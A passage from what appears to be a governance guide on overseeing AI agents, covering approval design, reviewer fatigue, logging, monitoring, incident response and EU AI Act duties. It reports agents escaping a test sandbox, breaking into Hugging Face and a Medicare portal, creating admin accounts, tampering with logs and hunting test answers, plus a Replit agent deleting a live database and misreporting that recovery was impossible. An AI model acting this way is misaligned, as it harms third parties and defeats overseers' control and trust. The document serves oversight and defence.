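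Requiring approval for every irreversible action is too broad a rule. Nobody can unsend a letter, so the agent in the hypothetical benefits office would need approval even for routine payslip requests. An unnecessary request does little harm, and staff can audit a sample later. But a letter telling a claimant that she owes €3,000 could do serious harm before anyone corrected it, so a caseworker should approve it first.

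A check outside the agent needs to trigger human approval for unusual actions, because an agent that has misread a file may show no sign of uncertainty. The invented office's payment system, for example, could hold any payment more than double the claimant's usual amount until a person approves it.

The office also has to decide what happens when no reviewer is available. IMDA advises refusing the action by default. Refusal is sensible when the agent wants to delete a document, but a claimant whose payment is delayed over a weekend may run out of money. The office should therefore keep a second reviewer on call for urgent payments.

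### What a request should show

Many approval requests give the reviewer too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request showed a command rather than its effect on the files. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also allows whatever code the script contains.

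A request that reads "Run payment tool, claim 512" would be just as uninformative. IMDA wants requests to be short and to make the risk clear. In the hypothetical office, a useful request would show that the agent proposes to pay €412 for March, €140 more than in February, to a bank account that changed nine days ago. It would also link to the payslip so that the caseworker could check the figure herself. She should not rely on the agent's written reasoning, which IMDA warns may not faithfully explain its actions. IMDA also suggests showing a confidence score, but the office should first check that high scores go with fewer errors, because otherwise the score would only give the reviewer false reassurance.

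An approval should cover only the exact action shown to the approver. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give agents. One interviewee had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected. If a claimant's bank details change after a caseworker approves a payment, the payment system should cancel the approval and ask for a new one.

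Refusals need to be similarly precise. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. If a caseworker rejects an income figure without saying that the method behind it is wrong, the agent may use the same method to produce another.

### When to edit the plan

Some errors are easier to see in a plan than in any single step. Suppose a claimant at the invented office worked for only half the year, and the agent plans to spread her annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, as Robodebt did. A caseworker who approves one step at a time will see 26 plausible entries. If the caseworker sees the plan first, she can remove the averaging and tell the agent to use the payslip for each fortnight. IMDA suggests that for complex cases, editing the plan may be more productive than accepting or rejecting it.

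Reviewing plans also fits the way people already work with coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each prompt led to about ten actions. A model classified the decisions, so the percentages are approximate.

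Editing the plan works best when an early choice determines many later steps and people can easily undo those steps. Editing the plan is not enough to safeguard a payment, because the agent may depart from the plan or misread a document while following it. The hypothetical office would still need human approval or a fixed check before sending the money.

### CodeBuddy's permissions

The Chinese technology company Tencent uses several of these ideas in CodeBuddy, a coding agent for its engineers. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, CodeBuddy can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lapses when the session ends. It also needs approval to fetch material from the internet or to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project or for that command. Users set rules to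 allow, refuse or ask about each external tool, and CodeBuddy checks whether they trust a newly connected server.

Teams can relax these defaults for a prototype or tighten them for a system that holds passwords or customer data. Adjusting them by project means fewer approval requests on low-risk work, but the protection then depends on someone classifying the project correctly and noticing when a prototype goes into real use.

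Permanent approvals for shell commands are the riskiest part of the design, because a shell command can do far more than edit one file. As a safeguard, Tencent's CodeBuddy looks for suspicious variations. For example, if a developer has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation, CodeBuddy can ask again when a later version also writes an unexpected file. Salerno and colleagues offer another reason for caution: repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

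CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, the command backs up a database, and the explanation calls it read-only because it does not modify the original. But the command also creates an unencrypted copy of the whole database, which a reviewer might want to know before approving it. Tencent does not report how many harmful commands its engineers have caught, so the case shows how to arrange permissions but not how well they work.

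### How carefully people approve

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering too many requests. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approvals defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

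These are people's own accounts, which probably make reviewers look more careful than they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 80 reports in which users had let the agent act without asking at all. Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's published figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. This could be because users are inattentive or because most of the requests are harmless.

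An experiment can separate these explanations because the researcher knows which requests people should refuse. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to allow or refuse each of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

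The group approved 96 of 238 out-of-scope requests, or 40.3%. Twelve of the 34 people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. The group approved about 94% of the actions that the task required, so people weren't simply agreeing to everything. Some of the out-of-scope approvals were also reasonable. Thirty people allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, and without that item the out-of-scope approval rate falls to about 32%. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made people more relaxed.

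In a second group of 44, a model cleared eight harmless actions, so people saw only ten requests. They still approved 46% of the out-of-scope ones. This suggests that reducing the number of requests will not by itself make people stricter, though the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to test fatigue over weeks. Showing the original task next to the proposed action might help, because reviewers who have forgotten what they asked for can't tell when the agent has gone beyond it.

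### What Anthropic's data show

People might stop approving each step because they have stopped paying attention, or because they have found another way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence on this. The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents built by its customers. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, including a sample of 500,000, but could see only isolated actions by customers' agents, of which it sampled 998,481.

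Claude Code asks for approval by default, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The auto-approval data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions within those few months was a very heavy user and may have differed from the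 others from the start.

Not every interruption is an act of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but experienced users still left about 91 of every 100 turns alone. Anthropic did not measure how many of those turns contained an error that someone should have stopped.

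The data come from one company, and those from its coding tool can't show how people would supervise agents in other fields. Programmers can run code and test it before release, as Anthropic points out, whereas checking work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. The data on customers' agents cover more fields, but nearly half of those actions were also in software engineering. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving people when they didn't.

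Anthropic advises policymakers not to require approval for every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports it. Requiring approval only for actions that appeared irreversible would have interrupted just 0.8% of the sampled actions.

Watching an agent and interrupting it can replace approval only if the person has time to interrupt or can undo the result. A programmer may have several minutes to notice that a coding agent is changing the wrong file, and can usually restore it. In the hypothetical office, a payment could go out within a second of the agent's command, so a caseworker watching the screen would be too late to stop it.

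### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces more plans, tool calls and explanations than a person can follow, so the person overseeing it starts to take shortcuts. She also does less of the underlying work herself, which erodes her skill and her sense of what is happening in each case. This leaves her badly prepared when something rare goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

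Mitchell and colleagues cite research on older automation, on automation bias and deskilling, and on brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite interviews in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some of their other evidence is weaker, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. Together, these sources are good evidence that people find it hard to stay attentive when a system is usually right.

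The claim that oversight "degrades the overseer" is a reasonable inference from related research, but much of the evidence concerns people who used AI to do their own work, not people who approved an agent's actions. The paper describes no study that measured how well reviewers caught an agent's errors before and after months of supervising it. Nobody has yet established how large the effect is or how quickly it develops.

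Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a fluent explanation without checking it, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success when training the next model. The new model produces even more fluent explanations, and reviewers check less. The loop depends on the developer training on approvals, so an organisation can ask its provider whether it does this and try to exclude its own reviewers' decisions from training by contract.

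Their remedies try to keep reviewers alert and skilled. A caseworker in the invented office could write down the amount she would pay before seeing the agent's figure, so that it does not anchor hers. That would be too slow for every claim but practical for ten a day. She could also take regular breaks from reviewing and handle some claims without the agent. Her manager should not set her a target for approvals per hour, and nobody whose bonus depends on the agent's output should review it. Breaks, rotation and separate roles don't depend on a reviewer noticing that she is tired.

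One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the harm is overstated and users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must follow and authorise as they happen. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Anthropic's experienced users did change how they supervised, although it is unclear whether they caught more errors as a result.

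Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong and make people trust a system too much, and that no interface can fix an excessive workload. This is their most convincing reply, because several of their remedies concern staffing and incentives, which software developers don't control.

A third view is that better training will make agents so reliable that they no longer need human oversight. The paper argues that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. It also argues that training on users' preferences could make the problem worse, since users often prefer fluent and agreeable answers. If agents did become more reliable, fewer errors would reach reviewers, but reviewers would also get less practice at finding them, so an organisation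 could not assume that its approval points still worked.

### How many requests can people review?

Suppose the hypothetical office requires approval whenever the agent requests a document, edits a record or makes a payment, and each claim involves one of each. At 1,000 claims a day, the agent would generate 3,000 approval requests, which would take 25 hours to review at 30 seconds each. That is the workload of just over three people working eight-hour days without breaks. Each would decide on 960 requests a day, with no time to open a payslip and compare it with the record.

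If the office instead selected 100 consequential requests and spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take 8.3 hours, a third of the time, and each request would get ten times as much attention. One person could almost finish them in a working day, but two people working half-days would be less likely to tire.

The office can't reach 100 by ignoring the rest, because its risk assessment requires a caseworker to approve every payment. It could give the agent fewer claims, or use a fixed rule to release payments that match last month's amount and go to an unchanged account. This would remove a human check from most payments, so the person who accepted the original risk would have to approve the rule, and auditors should sample the payments it releases.

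Reviewers also need to know the work. IMDA recommends that they have enough expertise to evaluate the agent's actions and training in how it typically fails. X0PA, a recruitment software company cited in IMDA's framework, trains its users to watch for agents that misinterpret unusual career paths. A benefits office could do the same for irregular earnings. Anthropic counted 15% of coding sessions by apparent novices as verified successes, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge. The people in these sessions were directing an agent rather than approving its actions, but the results suggest that a competent caseworker may be nearly as useful a reviewer as the office's leading expert.

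### Auditing the reviewers

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to decide. It treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but the rate is as ambiguous for agents as it is for a bank's models.

Suppose reviewers in the invented office override 2 of the day's 100 consequential requests. The override rate is 2% whether the agent made two errors and they caught both, or it made five and they caught 40%, letting three through.

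If reviews that should take five minutes take 20 seconds, the reviewers probably aren't opening the documents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews take longer for more complex requests, as they should if people are reading them. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', though such a reviewer may be either careless or the only one who is checking.

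Planted errors give more direct evidence, because the office knows how many there are. Each working day, it could insert one false request, such as a payment based on another person's payslip, among the real ones. The payment system must block these requests even if a reviewer approves them.

If reviewers caught 8 of the 20 planted errors, their catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. This would show that they miss a substantial share of the errors, but it is too imprecise to show whether a small change in procedure has helped. If they caught 40 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 30% to 50%. Twenty errors are also too few to measure individual performance well, because five reviewers would see only about four each.

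The office could combine the catch rate with the override rate to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Over the same 20 days, reviewers would see 2,000 real requests and override 40. If all 40 overrides were correct and represented 40% of the agent's errors, the agent would have made about 100 errors and reviewers would have missed about 60. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the number missed could plausibly be from about 20 to 170.

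This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the planted errors are too obvious, the reviewers will seem better at catching errors than they are. The office should base the planted errors on mistakes from its tests and real cases, and change them regularly so that staff don't learn to recognise them.

Managers should tell staff that the office plants errors, without saying when. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. If managers punished people for low override rates, reviewers could protect themselves by rejecting correct payments, and claimants would wait longer for their money. Managers would do better to treat a missed error as a reason for a break, retraining or a smaller workload. If the catch rate stays low after that, the office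 should stop counting the approval point as a safeguard and reduce what the agent may do.

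## Monitoring agents, stopping them and handling incidents

Reviewers will miss some of an agent's errors and never see many of its actions. An organisation therefore has to notice errors while the agent is working, stop the agent before it repeats them and repair the damage, all of which require good records.

### What a log must contain

Suppose a claimant at the invented benefits office complains in May that her March payment was too low. An investigator has to work out what the agent did with her claim two months earlier. For that payment, the log could hold these entries:

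| What to record | Invented example | What it tells the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Claims agent, model version 4.2, instructions dated 1 March | Which system acted, and in which version |
| Delegation | Started by caseworker 12, for claim 512 only | Whose authority the agent used |
| Tool call | Pay claim 512, €412, at 10:14; accepted | What the agent did and whether it took effect |
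| Data touched | Read payslip 88; changed monthly income from €400 to €560 | Which facts led to the result |
| Approval | Caseworker 12, at 10:13, after 45 seconds | Who checked the action, and for how long |

If payslip 88 belongs to someone else, the investigator can see the mistake in the fourth entry and search for every other claim in which the agent used that payslip.

Solozobov distinguishes evidence that staff followed a procedure from evidence that lets someone judge whether the decision was adequate. He argues that many logs hold enough to replay a decision but not enough to tell whether the right data was available or the model suited the case. Because an agent may act differently in a replay, the office has to save what the agent read and did at the time. Since the agent takes 20,000 steps a day, the office could keep full records for payments and shorter ones for routine steps.

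Shared credentials make a log less useful, because it can show that some agent acted without showing which one. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in described below that many of its research workloads shared one credential for a software service.

The agent should not be able to change its own log. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during that incident, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). In the invented office, the payment system could write the log and send it to storage that the agent has no credentials for.

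### Why the agent's own explanation is not enough

Logs often include the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Like the reasons in an approval request, this text may not reflect what led to the action.

An investigator should therefore compare each stated reason with the rest of the log. If the invented agent writes that it refused a claim because the payslip was missing, the list of files it opened will show whether it looked for one. Even a full transcript may be unreliable. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

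OpenAI now plans to monitor its models' written reasoning more widely. This is sensible if it treats suspicious reasoning as grounds to stop an agent but doesn't allow a risky action just because the reasoning looks innocent.

### Which events should raise an alert

Some events are unusual enough that the invented office should look at every one:

- The agent tries another route after a system has refused its request.
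- It uses a file, tool or web address that has nothing to do with the claim.
- It changes records much faster than usual.
- A new account, credential or agent appears that nobody asked for.
- An action has no matching approval, or part of the log is missing.

Fixed rules can detect most of these. A monitor that uses a model to judge whether a step looks harmful can catch subtler problems but will also raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of the day's 20,000 steps are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful steps and 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 209 alerts, and 9 of them will be real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take staff more than 17 hours, and after a few days of false alarms they might stop looking closely. The office could let the fixed rules pause the agent immediately and have staff check the monitor's alerts in order of possible harm.

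Other errors don't produce an unusual event, and the office may not learn that a decision was wrong until an appeal ends months later. For these, Solozobov suggests watching for shifts in the inputs, in how long decisions take and in how often people override them. If the invented agent had always requested a payslip in 30% of claims and the figure fell to 10%, someone should find out why. The reason may be harmless, such as more claimants attaching their payslips.

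### Refusing when approval fails

Refusal should be the default when the approval software crashes, just as it is when no reviewer is available. The office can make a payment an hour late, but it may never recover a wrong one.

Allowing the action instead would give the agent the most freedom when supervision had broken down. An agent can also cause the breakdown. At OpenAI, heavy activity by agents made a shared service unavailable on 4 July 2026. If the invented office's approval system let through any request left unanswered for ten minutes, an agent that flooded it would soon be working without approval. The same rule should apply to logging, so that the payment system carries out only what it can record.

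### When stopping comes too late

Suppose a fault makes the invented agent overwrite old claims records at two a second. Staff take 15 minutes to notice the alert, agree that it is serious and press the stop button. By then the agent has changed 2 × 60 × 15 = 1,800 records. Correcting them by hand at five minutes each would take 150 hours.

An automatic limit would pause the agent much sooner than a person would. If the agent normally updates one record per claim, it makes about two changes a minute. A rule that paused it after 20 changes in a minute would take effect after 10 seconds, with 20 records to repair. The rule would not catch an agent that made one wrong change an hour, so the office would still need to audit samples.

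A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, can also come too late. Restoring the database to its state 15 minutes earlier would undo the 1,800 changes, along with every valid entry that caseworkers made in that time. If nobody noticed the fault for three weeks, a rollback would erase three weeks of work. It would not recall letters or recover money that claimants had already spent.

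In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives. It did so in seconds, too fast for a stop button to help. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, wrote on X that he had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

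Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That separation was the missing control, since Lemkin's instruction was only text in a prompt. It is less clear why the agent deleted the data. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this is no more reliable than any other explanation a model generates, and the public account comes largely from posts by a customer and the supplier.

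### What to do in an incident

The invented office should agree on a procedure before it needs one:

1. **Halt the agent.** Whoever sees the alert should be able to do this without asking a manager. The stop has to block the agent's tool calls, because a message telling the model to stop is only another instruction.
2. **Revoke its credentials**, including any keys that could create new ones. Otherwise another copy of the agent could carry on.
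3. **Contain its sub-agents**, meaning any agents it started or passed work to. IMDA describes three common designs. In a sequence, the next agent may already be using the faulty output. A supervising agent may have called several others, and in a "swarm" the agents hand work to one another, so staff may have to stop them all.
4. **Reverse what can be reversed**, after copying the damaged data. Using the log to undo individual changes takes longer than a full rollback but keeps the caseworkers' valid entries.
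5. **Preserve the logs.** Staff should suspend automatic deletion and keep a copy that nobody can edit.
6. **Notify the people and organisations affected**, as well as the provider and any authority that the law requires. The first notice can say what is still unknown.
7. **Investigate** what the agent did, why the controls failed and whether the same thing happened elsewhere.
8. **Decide whether to restart.** The person who accepted the original risk should decide, after new tests, because the team with a growing backlog has a strong reason to restart early.

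Staff will hesitate to halt the agent if doing so leaves 1,000 claimants a day without a decision. The office therefore needs enough caseworkers to handle at least the urgent claims by hand. It should also practise the procedure and time it, since at night or on a weekend it may take longer than the 15 minutes in the example.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents left their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to a research model used only inside OpenAI. According to noze, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000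 messages on an unauthorized message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had received an alert two weeks earlier, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using a software service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after another alert, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

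OpenAI lacked a rule that such an alert stops the run, whatever the on-call staff think of it. The restart also came too early. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board, so staff had repaired the service without dealing with the agents' coordination. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

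Containment was also slow. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July, after a further alert. That day its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created. The day before, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access using material left over from the earlier activity, which shows why revoking the known credentials may not be enough. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the main model's family, but on 29 July it had to shut down another version it had since identified.

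OpenAI also says the safeguards in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, an organisation that switches off safeguards for a test needs stronger controls around the test.

Accounts of the agents' aim differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report also says the agents inferred that solutions might be stored there. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to noze's summary of their findings, the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring software worked. Hiding the answers would help if the agents were looking for them, but if they were trying to understand the scoring software, OpenAI would have to secure it.

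Critics also question how independent the investigation was. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who wrote the full report, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, though the web version of their report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes late May, when an OpenAI team had already seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

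A reader commenting on the investigation's LessWrong post called for the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR itself wants more access than it had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour at major developers. For the worst incidents, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

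### The Medicare portal in Australia

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June, and nobody noticed for almost two months. The agent, which also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it got into an old statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

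On 23 November 2026, the Australian government tabled papers in parliament that give a detailed timeline. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, published the timeline in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The discovery date comes from Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
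| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access while reviewing old activity | 53 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI had no live alert for agents that keep trying after a refusal, and no deadline for telling the organisations affected. It attributed the month between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people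 even with partial information.

Finding such incidents afterwards is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for them. Kwon said the company now monitors tests in real time, and that this allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. This is OpenAI's own account of a single case.

Services Australia had gaps in detection too. Kwon agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. That email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the agent. An organisation can't rely on an outside agent's operator to detect an intrusion, so it has to monitor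 its own systems.

The extent of the access to other sites is still unclear. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that, in September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said contacts with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal". OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. Services Australia had rated the Medicare incident low-impact. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese agreed that the direct effects were minor but considered the incident serious because the same behaviour elsewhere could do more harm.

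Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, including a duty for AI companies to report such incidents, but had not released the full report. Infobae noted that the announcement did not define when a model counts as out of control. Without a definition, a company that finds an agent probing a website after a refusal could still spend weeks deciding whether it has to report this.

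## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

When an agent causes harm, several people and companies have usually had a chance to prevent it. An organisation should decide in advance who is responsible for what, because after an incident each can blame another. The law assigns some of these responsibilities but leaves many to contracts and the courts.

### Dividing duties inside an organisation

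IMDA suggests dividing duties among four groups. Leaders decide which uses and data to allow, and how staff should escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Security staff set minimum safeguards and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users complete their training, follow the rules and report faults.

The professional services firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility similarly for an application in which three agents draft sections of internal reports. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, a "use case owner" remains accountable for the application's responsible use and confirms that it meets a legitimate need. A risk team advises on controls, the developers watch for model changes, and subject specialists check each draft. It is sensible to have the developers watch for model changes, since a specialist reading a draft would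 probably not notice that the model had changed. The case study doesn't describe what happened when a draft was wrong, so it is weak evidence that the division works.

IMDA's four groups don't include anyone who independently checks that the others have done their jobs, but the EU's code of practice for developers of the most advanced models does. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these developers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The invented benefits office could add assurance by asking an internal auditor, who does not report to the product team, to confirm that the agent's live permissions match what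 was approved.

### Responsibility along the supply chain

Most deployers don't build their agents alone. A model developer trains the language model, and a system provider builds the agent around it. Tool suppliers provide parts such as document search or a connection to a bank. One organisation can have several of these roles.

IMDA says deployers remain accountable for what their agents do. It advises them to check their contracts for terms on security, performance and data protection. Deployers should also ask suppliers what the agent can do and how it handles data, and request separate credentials for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, the deployer could choose another product or keep sensitive data away from the agent.

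A contract can determine which company reimburses the other, but it can't reduce what the office owes a claimant. *AI agent liability*, a guide for Australian businesses by the law firm Astris Law, warns that a vendor's terms don't bind customers or regulators and usually shift the risk of the agent's outputs onto the deployer.

### Who is responsible for one wrong payment?

Suppose the payslip that the invented office's agent used for claim 512 did belong to someone else, and the claimant received too little although a caseworker had approved the payment. The office owes the claimant the difference whoever made the mistake, and it should pay her before it finishes investigating. The investigator can then check each party's part:

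| Party | Duty | Sign that the party failed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Limit what the agent may pay and provide enough reviewers | Reviewers had 30 seconds for each request |
| Product team | Test whether the agent mixes up documents | No test claim contained another person's payslip |
| Security staff | Restrict the agent to the claim it is working on | The agent could open files from other claims |
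| Caseworker | Compare the payslip with the claim | She had enough time and training but did not open it |
| System provider | Disclose known faults and announce changes | It knew of similar mix-ups and did not tell the office |
| Tool supplier | Return the document that the agent requested | The search tool returned the wrong payslip |
| Model developer | Describe the model's limits | It left out known problems with reading documents |

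Several of these failures may have happened together. The caseworker is the easiest person to blame because her name is in the log, but if her managers gave her 960 requests a day, the main failure was theirs. The office should also make one person responsible for correcting this claim and any others affected.

### When the EU AI Act covers an agent

The EU's AI Act does not mention agents as a separate category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's existing definitions cover them, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) and has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) treats this as confirmation that the Act fully covers agents. The Commission was more cautious. It wrote "typically"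 because "agent" has no legal definition, and it called its views "only preliminary".

Most of the Act's demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use falls into one of eight areas listed in Annex III. The power of the model does not determine the classification. As the industry foundation AAIF points out in *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, an agent that summarises internal documents may carry few duties, while one that decides who receives an essential service may be high-risk. Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the invented claims agent would almost certainly be high-risk. An agent that only sorted incoming post might be exempt because its task is narrow and procedural, provided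 it did not profile claimants.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers may not know how customers will use them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which such a system counts as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if other materials suggest that high-risk uses are feasible.

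A deployer can also become a provider without intending to. Suppose the invented office buys a general office assistant and connects it to the claims database to decide claims. This changes the assistant's intended purpose and makes it a high-risk system, so the office takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. The original provider must then help with documentation, known faults and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use. If it did, the office could have all of a provider's duties but very little of the information needed to fulfil them.

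The office can't avoid being the deployer by having a contractor run the agent. Commission guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, discussed in the law firm Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), define the deployer as whoever is responsible for deciding to use the system and for how it is used. That responsibility "does not necessarily require technical control".

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. If the invented agent exchanges messages with claimants, its provider must make sure claimants know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, tools that only help a person who gives the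 final response are exempt, so the office's drafting assistant would not need a notice. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

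Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes a degree of control that agents may not allow. The hypothetical agent that overwrote 1,800 records could have done so even with a working stop button. But Article 14 also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a provider could hardly argue that a stop button was sufficient for an agent that changes two records a second.

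Article 26 sets out what deployers must do. For the invented office, the main duties would be to:

- use the agent according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
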